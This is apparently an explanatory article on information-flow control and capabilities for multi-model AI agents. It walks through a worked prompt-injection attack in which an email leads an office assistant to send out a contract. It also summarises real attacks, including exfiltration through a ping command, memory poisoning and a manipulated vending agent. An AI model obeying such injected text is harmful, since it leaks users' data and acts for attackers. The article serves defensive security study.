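# Information-flow control in systems of several AI models

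## Systems of several models and their two security questions

Information-flow control is a branch of computer security that deals with where data may go after a program reads it and what that data may influence. Computer scientists have worked on it since the 1970s, mostly for ordinary programs. In the last few years, several research groups have applied it to AI agents, in which a language model works through a task by calling external functions, known as tools, that search a mailbox, open a web page or send a message. Many of these products contain more than one model. One model, the planner, decides which steps to take, while others read documents or search the web and report back. The models exchange text, some of which comes from people nobody has vetted.

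### The loop and the office assistant

A language model only produces text. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe how an application turns that text into actions. The application sends the model the conversation so far and a description of the available tools. The model returns either ordinary prose or a string in a fixed format that names a tool and its arguments. Ordinary code parses that string, runs or rejects the tool call, appends the result to the conversation and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer for the user.

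Two details of this loop matter for security. A model's "tool call" is only a request, which the surrounding code can refuse. The code also joins the whole conversation, from the developer's instructions to the latest tool result, into a single string at every turn.

One example is an office assistant that works for Ruth, who runs purchasing at a mid-sized firm. Its planner receives her requests. A mail-reading model summarises incoming messages for the planner; it has no tools, so it is usually called a quarantined model. A separate agent does web research. The mail tool searches, reads and sends mail, the calendar tool books meetings, and every model can read and write a shared notes store. Models, agents, tools and stores are all components. The people and organisations behind them, such as Ruth, her employer or a supplier who writes to her, are principals.

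### One email, two failures

Prompt injection is text placed in data so that a model obeys it as an instruction. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) distinguish direct injection, which a user types into the chat, from indirect injection, which arrives in third-party content such as a web page or a tool result. The office assistant is exposed to indirect injection whenever somebody writes to Ruth.

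1. A stranger writes to Ruth in the manner of a supplier following up on a meeting. Among the pleasantries is a paragraph meant for the assistant: it should forward the signed supply contract to a "document verification" address.
2. Next morning Ruth tells the assistant to go through the new mail and deal with anything routine.
3. The planner requests the unread messages. The code runs the mail tool and passes the messages to the mail-reading model.
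4. The mail-reading model writes its summary. Under "action items" it lists the forwarding of the contract, with the address.
5. The summary enters the planner's context, meaning the text a model has before it when it produces its next output. There it looks like any other item on a to-do list. The planner requests a search for the contract, and the code returns the document.
6. The planner requests an email to the stranger's address with the contract attached. The code confirms that the assistant may send mail from Ruth's account, and sends it.

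The mail-reading model could not have sent anything itself. Its summary was enough.

Real cases look much like this. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. The email was written as a follow-up on restructuring materials and stated that the assistant had full authority to submit an employee's name and address to a compliance system. The attack worked half the time in testing. Lecture slides from UT Austin cite EchoLeak, in which one email made Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out files.

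Ruth's case involved two separate security failures. A stranger's text determined what the assistant did, which violated integrity, the property that only trusted sources have influenced a piece of data or a decision. A private document also reached an outsider, which violated confidentiality, the property that data reaches only those allowed to read it.

Data leaks and prompt injections can each occur without the other. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an engineering article, describes a leak that involves no injected instruction. A user named Alex asks an agent to handle his unanswered mail. One message, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet. An agent that has read both messages may include the figures in its reply to Marco. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes the opposite case,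 using a model that the company trained to find prompt injections. GPT-Red attacked an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, and got it to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order. The harm came entirely from the agent's actions, and would have been the same if the agent had no access to secrets. Every consequential action (a tool call with effects that matter, such as sending mail or paying money) therefore raises two questions: whose data influenced it, and who will learn what from it.

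### Why permissions do not catch it

Ruth had allowed the assistant to read her mailbox, including contracts, because it could not find things for her otherwise. She had also allowed it to write to new correspondents, because purchasing often requires that. Access control enforces such permissions by checking, one operation at a time, whether a component may perform that operation on a given resource. Every operation in the attack passes this check. The fault lay in how information flowed from a stranger's paragraph to the choice of recipient, and from the contract to the outgoing message. Ruth could not have granted or withheld permission for either flow, because neither is an operation that access control checks.

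She could tighten the grants. If she removed the assistant's right to send, it would be safe but not much use. A list of approved recipients would have stopped the stranger, but it would do nothing about Marco, a colleague who would be on any such list. Confining the assistant to a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and networks, has the same problem. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) observe in *Language-Based Agent Control* that sandboxes enforce coarse rules about files and networks and struggle with a rule as simple as never sending customer A's data to customer B.

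*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, examines eleven real attacks on agents. In one of them, the coding agent Claude Code required human approval for many shell commands that could send data out, but let the network-testing command "ping" run without it. An injected instruction made the agent read secret keys from a file and send them out in the address lookup that "ping" triggers. The agent had permission both to read the file and to run the command. The paper classifies all eleven attacks as information-flow failures and finds excessive privileges in roughly half. The cases were chosen to support the paper's position, so these counts don't show how common such failures are, but they do suggest that many of the attacks would have worked even with tighter permissions.

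Information-flow control applies rules to the path that data takes through the system. The system labels each piece of data with who may read it and which sources influenced it, and carries the labels over to anything derived from that data. Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy, a step called the policy check. Microsoft's article states two policies: untrusted data may never influence a consequential action, and data may leave only for destinations that its confidentiality label allows. The email in step 6 violates both policies, because the planner chose the recipient after reading a stranger's text and the stranger is not permitted to read the contract.

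Access control is still useful, because an assistant with no access to the payroll files cannot leak them, whatever its labels. Access control governs whether a component obtains the data, while information-flow control governs what happens to the data afterwards. The position paper recommends both mechanisms.

### Why the check sits outside the model

Teaching these rules to the planner instead is difficult, partly because the loop packs everything into a single string. Databases once had a similar weakness, since text typed into a web form could run as a command. Engineers fixed it with prepared statements, which keep the command and the data apart, but language models have no equivalent. As *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out, they take in trusted instructions and untrusted data as one stream of tokens, and markers that delimit the two have not stopped persistent attackers.

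The code that executes tool calls, on the other hand, is well placed to enforce the rules because every action has to pass through it, and no wording in an email can alter the result of comparing two lists of permitted readers. The position paper likens the arrangement to an operating system, which treats each running program as untrusted and checks its requests. The check blocks the forbidden email whether the planner followed an injected instruction, misread Ruth's request or had some defect left over from training. Microsoft offers a similar rule of thumb, that anything an agent can do in response to a user's prompt can also result from a model's mistake or an attacker's injection.

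Many products currently ask a person for approval at this point. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that GitHub's Copilot Chat performs read-only tool calls by itself and requires the user's approval for the rest. People who approve dozens of harmless requests a day stop reading them, which Costa and colleagues call confirmation fatigue. A policy check on labels can limit approval requests to calls that break a rule.

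The check enforces the policy as written, which may not match what Ruth meant. Strict policies also block harmless work. Kolluri and colleagues put the loss in completed tasks at up to 30 per cent on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Few people would accept these drawbacks if models could resist injection by themselves.

### How far models resist by themselves

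In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions published the broadest test of the alternative, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). They tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users themselves to get round a model's safety training). Some of the defences reword the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, some place a separate detector before or after the model, and some plant a hidden test signal. For most of them, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. When attackers could adapt to each defence and use large amounts of computing power, the success rate rose above 90 per cent for most of the twelve. The earlier evaluations had mainly used fixed collections of attack texts, so they had measured resistance to attacks that were already known.

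The detectors also sit outside the planner, but they are models too, so an attacker can search for text that gets past both the detector and the planner at once. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attempts. Placing a check outside the planner is evidently not enough, because the check must also be one that text cannot manipulate.

Two months later OpenAI wrote, as Fortune (2025) reported, that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams. The company has since trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, by self-play, rewarding it for each valid success and the defending models for resisting while still finishing their original tasks. GPT-Red found working attacks against the older model GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human testers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6,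 and GPT-Red's success rate against that model fell below 4 per cent on scenarios held out from training. Wallace and colleagues, who built GPT-Red, still write that "robustness remains far from solved".

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the next model resisted 99.79 per cent of individual indirect attempts in the company's automated tests, up from 96.23 per cent. That is impressive for a single attempt, but anybody can email Ruth as often as they like. If every attempt were independent and had those odds, a sender would have an even chance of at least one success after about 330 emails. This calculation is only illustrative, because real attempts are not independent and few attackers are as good as GPT-Red. The system card also includes a test with repeated attempts, run by the security company Gray Swan. Over 15 attempts per scenario, attacks succeeded an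 estimated 8.5 per cent of the time against Astra and 27.0 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol.

A model's measured resistance to prompt injection also depends on which model is attacking it. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report from November, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had sixteen cooperating agents search for injections in 100 simulated tasks, with up to 320 tries per task. When weaker Gemini models drove the agents, Gemini 4 Argon withstood the first 150 tries in every task. When Argon itself drove them, it withstood the first 150 tries in 87 per cent of tasks and all 320 in 66 per cent. Three leading open-weight models held out in 1 per cent. The team had switched off Google's defences outside the model and counted any irrelevant tool call specified by the attacker as a success, though most of these calls were harmless in themselves,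 so the results do not measure how often such attacks would cause real harm. The experiment does show that each more capable model can also be used as a more capable attacker. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that defences should perhaps not rely on hardening the model alone. *Climbing the Hill* (2026), a separate study that trained an attacking model against progressively tougher targets, also found frontier models and current defences still vulnerable.

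There is little direct evidence so far that outside checks fare better against adaptive attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tried such attacks on one outside defence and found that attack success went from 4.2 to 2.6 per cent, but the test was very small (n = 3) and used a single open-weight model. The case for outside enforcement depends more on how it works than on such results.

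### Who and what counts as trusted

Any such mechanism protects against some adversaries and assumes that other parties behave well. Like earlier work, Kolluri and colleagues trust the user, the planner's model and the code of the tools, but assume that data sources may contain injections. Costa and colleagues also trust the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions. Their adversary cannot observe communication between the application and the model, but can tamper with outside data and observe the effects of some tool calls. Even a web search, for example, may show up in a site's visitor statistics.

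In the office assistant, Ruth, the planner model and the programs behind the mail and calendar tools are trusted, while the contents of emails and web pages are untrusted. The notes store is neither wholly trusted nor wholly untrusted, because a note is only as trustworthy as the information that went into it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a past flaw of this kind in ChatGPT's macOS app. An instruction from an untrusted document or website got into the app's long-term memory, and from then on the app sent the user's conversations to an attacker's server.

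Trusting the planner model means assuming that nobody has tampered with it and that, on clean input, it pursues Ruth's request. It does not mean assuming that the model withstands a well-written email, so the evidence that models can be misled does not contradict the assumption. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* instead treats the model as untrusted from the start and trusts only the operating system, the sandbox, the policy and the code that enforces it. The choice matters in practice because any of these assumptions can fail. Under the usual assumption, a system may let the planner send a contract wherever it proposes, provided that it has so far read only Ruth's own words. Under the stricter one, the policy must specify where the contract may go even when the planner has read nothing else.

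## Labels on data and messages

The policy check uses labels, which record who may read a piece of data and which sources influenced it. To compare and combine labels, developers of AI agents can use the rules that Denning (1976) worked out for ordinary programs in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*.

### The order and the join

Denning begins with a set of labels and a relation between them. "A may flow to B", which later authors write as A ⊑ B, means that the policy permits information labelled A to enter a file, message or variable labelled B. The simplest system has two labels, public and secret, and forbids only flow from secret to public. Some pairs of labels permit no flow in either direction. In a system that holds medical and financial records, for example, medical information may not enter a purely financial file, nor financial information a purely medical one.

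The relation has to be transitive, meaning that if A may flow to B and B may flow to C, then A may flow to C. Otherwise a program could copy a value from one place to a second and then to a third, with each step allowed, and produce a result that the policy forbids. Denning points out that, because of transitivity, a sequence of operations respects the order if each operation does. In a system of several models, code can therefore check each hand-over separately, from the mail-reading model to the planner and from the planner to the mail tool, without reconstructing the whole route.

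Planners usually draw on several sources, so the system also needs a rule for combining labels. The join of A and B, written A ⊔ B, is the least restrictive label that keeps every restriction of both. This means that A and B may both flow to A ⊔ B, and that A ⊔ B may flow to any label that both A and B may flow to. A report that draws on medical and financial records may be written only to files that are allowed to hold both. The order in which labels are joined makes no difference, so code can keep one running label for a conversation and join each new item's label to it on arrival.

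A finite set of labels is a lattice if it has a partial order, a join for every pair of labels and a lowest label. Tracking agents uses little lattice theory beyond this.

### Confidentiality and integrity

The confidentiality rules date back to Bell and LaPadula's *Secure Computer Systems* (1973). Sandhu's 1993 tutorial, *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, reduces the Bell-LaPadula model to two rules. A program may read a file only if the file's label may flow to the program's label, and it may write to a file only if the program's label may flow to the file's label.

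The rule on writing stops a program with access to secrets from writing anything public. Sandhu explains why with an example. Tom lets Dick, but not Harry, read a private file. Dick opens it in a text editor that Harry wrote, and without Dick's knowledge the editor copies the file to a place where Harry can open it. The editor uses only permissions that Dick holds. Under the rule on writing, the copy must be labelled at least as secret as the original, so Harry cannot read it. Sandhu adds that the rule applies to programs and not to people, because a person with access to secrets can be trusted to write a harmless memo, whereas a program may contain somebody else's code. A planner that has read a stranger's email is in much the same position as the editor, because it does useful work for Ruth but the stranger may have determined part of what it does.

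Biba proposed matching rules for integrity, under which low-integrity information may not flow into anything of high integrity. *SPA* (2026), a paper on agents that persist from one request to the next, applies this principle to tool calls, where untrustworthy data should not influence an action that requires trustworthy inputs. Diagrams of Biba's model usually put high integrity at the top, with information flowing down, while those of Bell and LaPadula's model show information flowing up. Sandhu shows that this difference is only a drawing convention, and that both models can use the same mechanisms if the integrity diagram is inverted.

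The two-level lattice for integrity is trusted ⊑ untrusted. Trusted data is at the bottom because it is the least restricted. It may enter any computation, while untrusted data may not enter a trusted one. Pairing this lattice with public ⊑ secret gives four labels, from (trusted, public) at the bottom to (untrusted, secret) at the top. The join combines the integrity and secrecy parts separately. The two parts need separate scales because, as Sandhu notes, a program could read and write only at its own level if one scale served for both.

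### Named readers and writers

Two levels are not enough for an office, where one person may be allowed to read a document that another is not. Costa and colleagues therefore also describe labels made of sets of people.

Suppose that Ruth, Daniel from the legal department and Mei from finance may read the supply contract. Ruth, Mei and Oskar, who runs the warehouse, may read the demand forecast. A summary that draws on both documents may go only to people who could have read both:

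{Ruth, Daniel, Mei} ∩ {Ruth, Mei, Oskar} = {Ruth, Mei}

The join of two sets of permitted readers is therefore their intersection. The label {Ruth} would have been just as safe, but it would have excluded Mei unnecessarily. Data may flow from a larger set of readers to a smaller one, but not the reverse.

Possible writers combine in the opposite manner. Ruth and Daniel drafted the contract, and Helga, a sales manager at the supplier, wrote a quotation. A comparison of the two documents could contain something from any of them:

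{Ruth, Daniel} ∪ {Helga} = {Ruth, Daniel, Helga}

The union lists everyone who might have influenced the comparison, so it includes Helga even if none of her wording survives. A decision based on this set requires the policy to list the trusted writers. If the policy lists only employees of Ruth's firm, the comparison is untrusted because the union includes Helga.

Intersecting two labels is enough to catch the leak to Marco in Microsoft's engineering article. Alex and Priya may read Priya's email with the sales figures, and Alex and Marco may read Marco's question. A reply based on both has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent may not send it to Marco without asking. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the reply's label would have been {Alex, Marco} and the agent could have sent it.

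A firm with n employees has 2ⁿ possible sets of readers, but few of them occur in practice. Sandhu cites a lattice, based on military practice, that had 1,024 possible labels, only 21 of which were in use.

### The tracking loop

Costa and colleagues add labels to the ordinary loop of model queries and tool calls as follows.

1. The code labels the developer's instructions and Ruth's request, by default as trusted and public.
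2. It adds each new message to the conversation and joins the message's label to the context label, which is the join of the labels of everything the model has in its context.
3. It queries the model and gives the output the whole context label.
4. If the output is a tool call, the tool's name and every argument carry that label. The code runs the policy check and refuses the call if the check fails.
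5. Otherwise it runs the tool. The result gets the join of the labels on the call, on its arguments and on every stored item that the tool may have read. Any stored item that the tool may have changed gets the same label.
6. The result enters the conversation as a new message, and the loop returns to step 2.

A language model differs from an ordinary program at step 3. An analyst can often see which variables went into a program's result, but nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context shaped a given sentence from a model, so the code assumes that all of them did. This assumption is old. For programs whose workings are unknown, Sandhu advises treating every possible flow as an actual one, and Denning already allowed a running program's label to depend on the labels of everything it had accessed.

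Under step 5, if the planner reads a stranger's email and then saves a note to the notes store, the note is labeled untrusted and keeps that label when the planner opens it three weeks later. The injected instruction in ChatGPT's long-term memory was dangerous because the app kept no record that it was untrusted.

The table follows the planner's context label through the attack on Ruth, assuming that the stranger's message is the only new mail.

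| What enters the context | Possible writers | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's request | Ruth | everyone |
| Summary of the stranger's email | Ruth, the stranger | Ruth, the stranger |
| Supply contract | Ruth, the stranger, Daniel | Ruth |

The planner now requests an email to the stranger with the contract attached, and this call carries the label in the last row. The label lists the stranger as a possible writer but not as a permitted reader, so the code blocks the call. The code would also block sending the contract to Mei from this context. She is allowed to read the contract, but the email that the planner has read was not addressed to her. Labels that become too strict in this way are the method's main practical difficulty, which a later section covers.

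### Two policies and what each one misses

For the check in step 4, Costa and colleagues state the two policies from Microsoft's article more exactly. The trusted-context policy permits a consequential action only if the join of the labels on the tool call and all its arguments is trusted. The permitted-readers policy permits a call that sends data out only if every recipient, such as an addressee of an email or a member of a group chat, is a permitted reader of that data. Displaying a link or image from an unapproved website can also pass data to whoever runs the site, so Microsoft suggests treating such links as public channels.

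If the assistant enforced only the permitted-readers policy, a stranger's email could make it cancel Ruth's meetings. The email could also make it tell Mei that a supplier has changed its bank account, provided that Mei may read everything in the context. Neither action would send a secret outside the firm, and the policy would allow both. The policy would still limit the damage, because even a fully hijacked planner could not directly send data to people who may not read it.

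The trusted-context policy alone stops strangers from influencing actions, but it lets the planner send any data to anyone as long as the planner has read only trusted material. If Ruth asks for a delivery update to be sent to all suppliers, the planner might include one supplier's prices from an internal file. Costa and colleagues point out that such releases can occur only in a trusted context, and say that they can therefore be assumed to be intentional. Researchers use the term robust declassification when confidential data may become more widely readable but an attacker cannot cause this. The assumption that a release is intentional is reasonable if Ruth asked for it, but weak if the planner made a mistake.

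A system that accepts either policy can allow leaks that it would block if it required both. A sample policy in Microsoft's article covers posting to a Teams channel. The code looks up the channel's current members and allows the message if either the context is trusted or every member may read the text. Otherwise, it asks the user. Under the same rule, a mail tool would stop the leak to Marco only if it counted at least one of the two emails as untrusted. If it treated mail from colleagues as trusted, it would send the figures.

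Costa and colleagues tested the loop on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the planner and variants of the two policies. The checks reduced the number of successful injections from 152 to zero. The attacks used fixed texts, but this limitation matters less for a defence that compares labels than for one that relies on a model's judgement. The figure of zero depends on what counts as an attack. AgentDojo's automatic scoring still recorded 11 successes in the travel tasks and 7 in the Slack tasks. The researchers inspected such cases by hand and discounted them because the code had blocked the call, the policy permitted the action, or the injection had altered only the text of an answer. The count would be above zero if misleading answers were included.

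In the absence of attacks, this simple form of tracking reduced the share of office tasks completed from 75 to 37 per cent, of banking tasks from 99 to 38 per cent and of Slack tasks from 93 to 20 per cent. The share of travel tasks completed did not fall, because many travel tools were allowed to run in an untrusted context as long as no confidential data leaked.

### A report from the web-research agent

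Ruth asks the assistant to find out whether Helga's company has recalled any products and to tell Daniel. The planner sends the question to the web-research agent. The planner treats this agent like any other tool, so the same loop applies, and the first check happens before the agent opens any web page.

A web search query reaches outsiders, so its audience is everyone. If the planner has only Ruth's request in its context, the query is public and the code allows the search. If the planner has already opened the contract, only Ruth, Daniel and Mei may read what it writes, so the code refuses the search. The code refuses even a query that contains only the company's name, because the planner's choice of words could in principle encode a price.

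The web-research agent has its own context label, which becomes untrusted when the agent reads its first page. In the system that Zhou and colleagues built, a subordinate agent can still call tools after reading untrusted data, but the labels restrict those calls. Ruth's agent could therefore keep reading public pages, but a request to change her calendar would fail.

Its report to the planner carries the join of the labels on everything in its context, so the report is untrusted and public, even though Ruth's firm runs the agent and wrote its instructions. Once the planner has read the report, its own context is untrusted too. When the planner then requests the email to Daniel, the request satisfies the permitted-readers policy, because anybody may read public web pages, but it violates the trusted-context policy. Ruth asked for exactly this email, but the labels don't show whether the planner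 is following her request or a sentence on some web page. The code can either ask her or hide the report from the planner in a variable, so that no web text influences the decision to send. A later section explains how to hide data in variables.

### Who sets the label

The web-research agent must not label its own report, because a page that can make the agent write a false statement can also make it write "source verified" above it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore counts the labels, and the code that propagates and enforces them, among the parts of the system that have to be trusted. In Microsoft's prototype, the model writes the message, and ordinary code puts the labels in a separate metadata field of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools.

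Mao, Meng and colleagues (2025) built *AgentSafe*, which also sorts messages between agents by security level but checks the sender's identity partly by having a language model extract identity claims from the message itself. They tested it with six agents and one attacker. Against attacks that manipulated identity, the defence held 77 per cent of the time after five rounds of conversation and 46 per cent after fifty on one dataset, and 72 and 44 per cent on another. That was still about twice the rate without the system. Against attacks that mixed up authorisations, it still held more than 80 per cent of the time after fifty rounds. The model-based identity check may have caused the decline, because it reads the attacker's text, but the experiment does not isolate its effect.

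Cryptographic signatures identify a message's sender more reliably, and *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) proposes binding the verified sender to the message as a label that follows the content into the receiving agent's memory. The paper also notes that an authenticated message may still contain malicious instructions. For example, a signature on the web-research agent's report would show that the report came from that agent, but the report would still contain untrusted web text, possibly written by an attacker.

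The developer who connects a tool usually chooses the first label for data that the tool brings in from outside. Some choices are easy. Costa and colleagues, for example, take the permitted readers of an email to be its sender and recipients. Trust is harder to assign. Microsoft worked with GitHub to label files and issues from public code repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. This is a sensible default, but if an employee pastes a customer's bug report into a private repository, a stranger's text is then labelled as trusted. Later checks will not detect the mistake, because every later label depends on the first one. A later section discusses whether to believe the labels at all when the tool belongs to another organisation.

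### How finely to label

The simplest arrangement is one label per message, but this loses information because most tool results contain parts that need different labels. In an email, the mail server can confirm the sender's domain and the time of arrival, while the sender writes the subject and body. Costa and colleagues therefore let developers label individual fields of a structured result, and a field's label also covers everything nested inside it. Microsoft's prototype does the same for tool calls, so the text of an outgoing message can have different permitted readers from the rest of the request.

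Field labels help only if the code can keep the restricted fields away from the planner. The planner can sort Ruth's mail and remain trusted if it receives only senders and arrival times. If it reads a whole email, the field labels join, and its context becomes as untrusted as it would be with a single label on the email.

More labels also mean more chances to get one wrong. In one AgentDojo banking task, the agent must change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. Costa and colleagues labelled amounts and dates as trusted and the subject line as untrusted, so the code hid the subject line from the planner. The planner flagged a transaction as suspicious because its amount was large, and changed the password without reading the subject line, so its context was still trusted. Costa and colleagues correctly describe this as permitted by the policy. But they had labelled a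 field as untrusted only if some attack in the benchmark used it. In a real bank, the sender chooses the amount and could have triggered the password change with a large enough payment.

A still finer scheme would label stretches of text within a field, since Daniel's email may quote three lines from Helga. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this as an open problem, because nothing in the model's stream of tokens marks where one source ends and the next begins. It suggests using existing boundaries, such as those between messages or between text from different websites. Others try to trace influence more precisely. Agent-Sentry, for example, tracks whether untrusted sources influenced the sensitive arguments of a tool call, according to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026). However, finer labels don't help with text a model has written under the cautious rule in step 3,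 because every word gets the label of the whole context.

### Labels in shipping software

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 59 papers and 21 production agent systems as of April 2026. Eight of the papers proposed some form of trust or data labelling, but none of the production systems had it. Sixteen of the systems let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 15 asked for approval while the agent was running. Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of labelling in production systems mainly to a mismatch with how people think, since labelling requires users to reason about where data came from in terms of lattices and information flow.

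On 20 May 2026, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced labels in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. The feature follows the design of Costa and colleagues. Labels mark data as trusted or untrusted, and as public, private or "user identity", the highest confidentiality level, which covers data such as credentials. A tool that acts on the outside world can be configured to refuse an untrusted context and to accept data only up to a chosen confidentiality level. These two settings correspond to the trusted-context and permitted-readers policies, although three fixed levels cannot express that Priya may read a figure and Marco may not.

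This release does not quite overturn the survey's count of zero. Microsoft's documentation still marks the feature as experimental and supports only Python, though it promises a .NET version. GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding assistant for the command line, has similar experimental support, which must be switched on and covers only selected tools. An optional toolkit for developers is also not yet a product in which labels protect every user. But the release does weaken the survey's explanation, because in Microsoft's design the developer assigns the labels. An end user like Ruth would at most see a request for approval that names the tool and the label that caused the block.

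Whoever connects the tools has to do the work of labelling. To connect an existing MCP server to Microsoft's experimental gateway, a developer has to describe the structure of each tool's results, write a short function that derives the labels of the results from those of the arguments, and write a policy or choose a ready-made one. The office assistant needs at least seven tools (to search, read and send mail, book meetings, read and write notes, and query the web-research agent). For those seven, the developer has to write and maintain up to 21 pieces of configuration. Microsoft also describes a method that takes less work because it relies on hints many tools already carry. For instance, code can always allow a tool that only reads and has no contact with the outside world, and can treat everything from a tool with outside contact as untrusted. The resulting labels are coarser, and their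 accuracy depends on the hints.

Developers will forget to label some tools, so the default label matters. According to the announcement in May, Agent Framework treated a tool without a label as trusted and public. The current documentation gives the default as untrusted and public, and describes this as failing closed, meaning that an oversight leads to a refusal rather than a breach. That is right for integrity but wrong for confidentiality. If Ruth's developer forgets to label the tool that fetches contracts, the contracts count as public, and a check on confidentiality alone will allow them to be sent out. Developers can change the default, and the framework also has a trial mode that tracks labels and logs violations without blocking anything. A contract wrongly labelled as public would not appear in that log, because sending it violates no policy.

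## Capabilities and the confused deputy

A wrongly labelled contract does less damage if the component holding it cannot send it anywhere. Labels therefore work best alongside tight control over which component can call which tool. Most systems grant such rights to a whole account or program at once. Engineers had already run into the flaw in this approach in the 1970s.

### The compiler and the billing file

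Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler was in a directory named SYSX, which also held the company's billing records. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on the use of language features in a SYSX file, so it had a licence to write to any file in that directory. One user learned the billing file's name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had its licence, the operating system opened the file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

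Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could not refuse output files in other directories, because users had good reasons to want their output there. It also could not refuse everything in SYSX, since some users might have legitimate access to that directory. A list of sensitive files would have needed updating whenever somebody added a sensitive file. The rules for opening a file kept growing, and the last version Hardy wrote down contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

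He attributes the error to the compiler having authority from two sources, its user and its licence, with no way to specify which one to use for a given file. A confused deputy is a program that, like this compiler, acts for somebody else and mistakenly uses its own authority to do what that person had no right to do. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

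The mistake depends on ambient authority, which a program has because of what it is or whose account it runs under, and which it uses without specifying which permission a request relies on. Ruth's planner has a great deal of it. The stranger's email contained only an address and a description of a document, and the planner used its standing access to Ruth's account to turn them into a message with the contract attached. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) describes a similar attack on an agent connected to the code-hosting site GitHub. The agent was reading problem reports in a public repository, and one of them contained an instruction to copy data from private repositories into a public one. The agent could do so because its single access token covered them all.

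### A reference that includes the right to use it

A capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and grants the right to use it. The idea dates from a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn. In Hardy's solution, the compiler holds one capability for the statistics file, and the user gives it another for the debugging output. For each write, the compiler must choose one of the two, and that choice determines both where the data goes and whether the write is allowed. A user who isn't allowed to write to the billing file has no capability for that file to give the compiler, and knowing the file's name doesn't help.

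Keeping capabilities unforgeable takes some care because language models can write any string. If the capability were a secret code in the model's context, an injected instruction could make the model reveal it. Code outside the model therefore has to keep the real reference. Alhindi runs agents on seL4, a small operating-system kernel with machine-checked proofs of its security. The kernel stores each program's capabilities in memory that the program cannot access, and the program refers to them by position. An agent can request whatever is in slot 9, but if its own slot 9 is empty, the kernel rejects the request. The kernel also attaches a number identifying the caller to each call, so a tool does not have to rely on what an agent writes about its own identity.

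Capabilities are less effective against a planner's confusion than they were against the compiler's. The compiler's code was correct and always kept track of which file served which purpose. A planner chooses its next step after reading a mixture of texts, so if it holds one capability for the contract and another for mailing anybody, text from a stranger can still lead it to use both. The protection comes from dividing the work so that the component handling the stranger's message holds only what that job requires, which might be the message and a handle for replying to it.

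### Weaker copies and revocation

Attenuation means passing on a weaker capability than one's own, and revocation means withdrawing a capability after granting it. Both apply when Ruth asks whether Helga's company has recalled any products. The planner can fetch any public page, but the web-research agent needs only the company's own site and the public recall register.

1. The planner asks the code to derive a new handle from its own. The new handle can only read pages, from those two sites, at most sixty times, and expires in twenty minutes.
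2. The code confirms that these limits lie within what the planner holds, and places the handle in the research agent's table. The agent receives no handle for mail, the calendar or the contract.
3. The agent requests a page from the recall register. The code checks the site, the time and the count, and fetches the page.
4. A page on the company's site contains an injected instruction to visit a third site and to email Ruth's contacts. If the agent obeys, the code refuses the first request because the handle does not cover that site. The second fails because the agent has no handle for mail.
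5. The agent returns its report, and the code revokes the handle along with any weaker copies that the agent passed on.

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, expresses step 2 as a formula. A scope consists of permitted resources R, action types A and data classifications D, together with a set X of prohibited combinations of actions. When one agent delegates to another, the second agent's scope is

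(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

where the first scope is the delegating agent's and the second is the most that the new agent's role allows. Permissions intersect and prohibitions accumulate, much as permitted readers and possible writers do when labels join. Muruaga proves that the set of resources an agent can affect never grows along a chain of delegation. For the scope this is nearly immediate, because an intersection cannot be larger than either of its parts. Allowances need more care. If the research agent had used fifty of its sixty requests and could give a helper a fresh sixty, the limit would mean little, so the proof requires each delegate to start with everything its predecessor has already spent. The theorem covers a single chain. Two helpers working side by side could each spend the same remaining ten requests unless the code kept one count for both.

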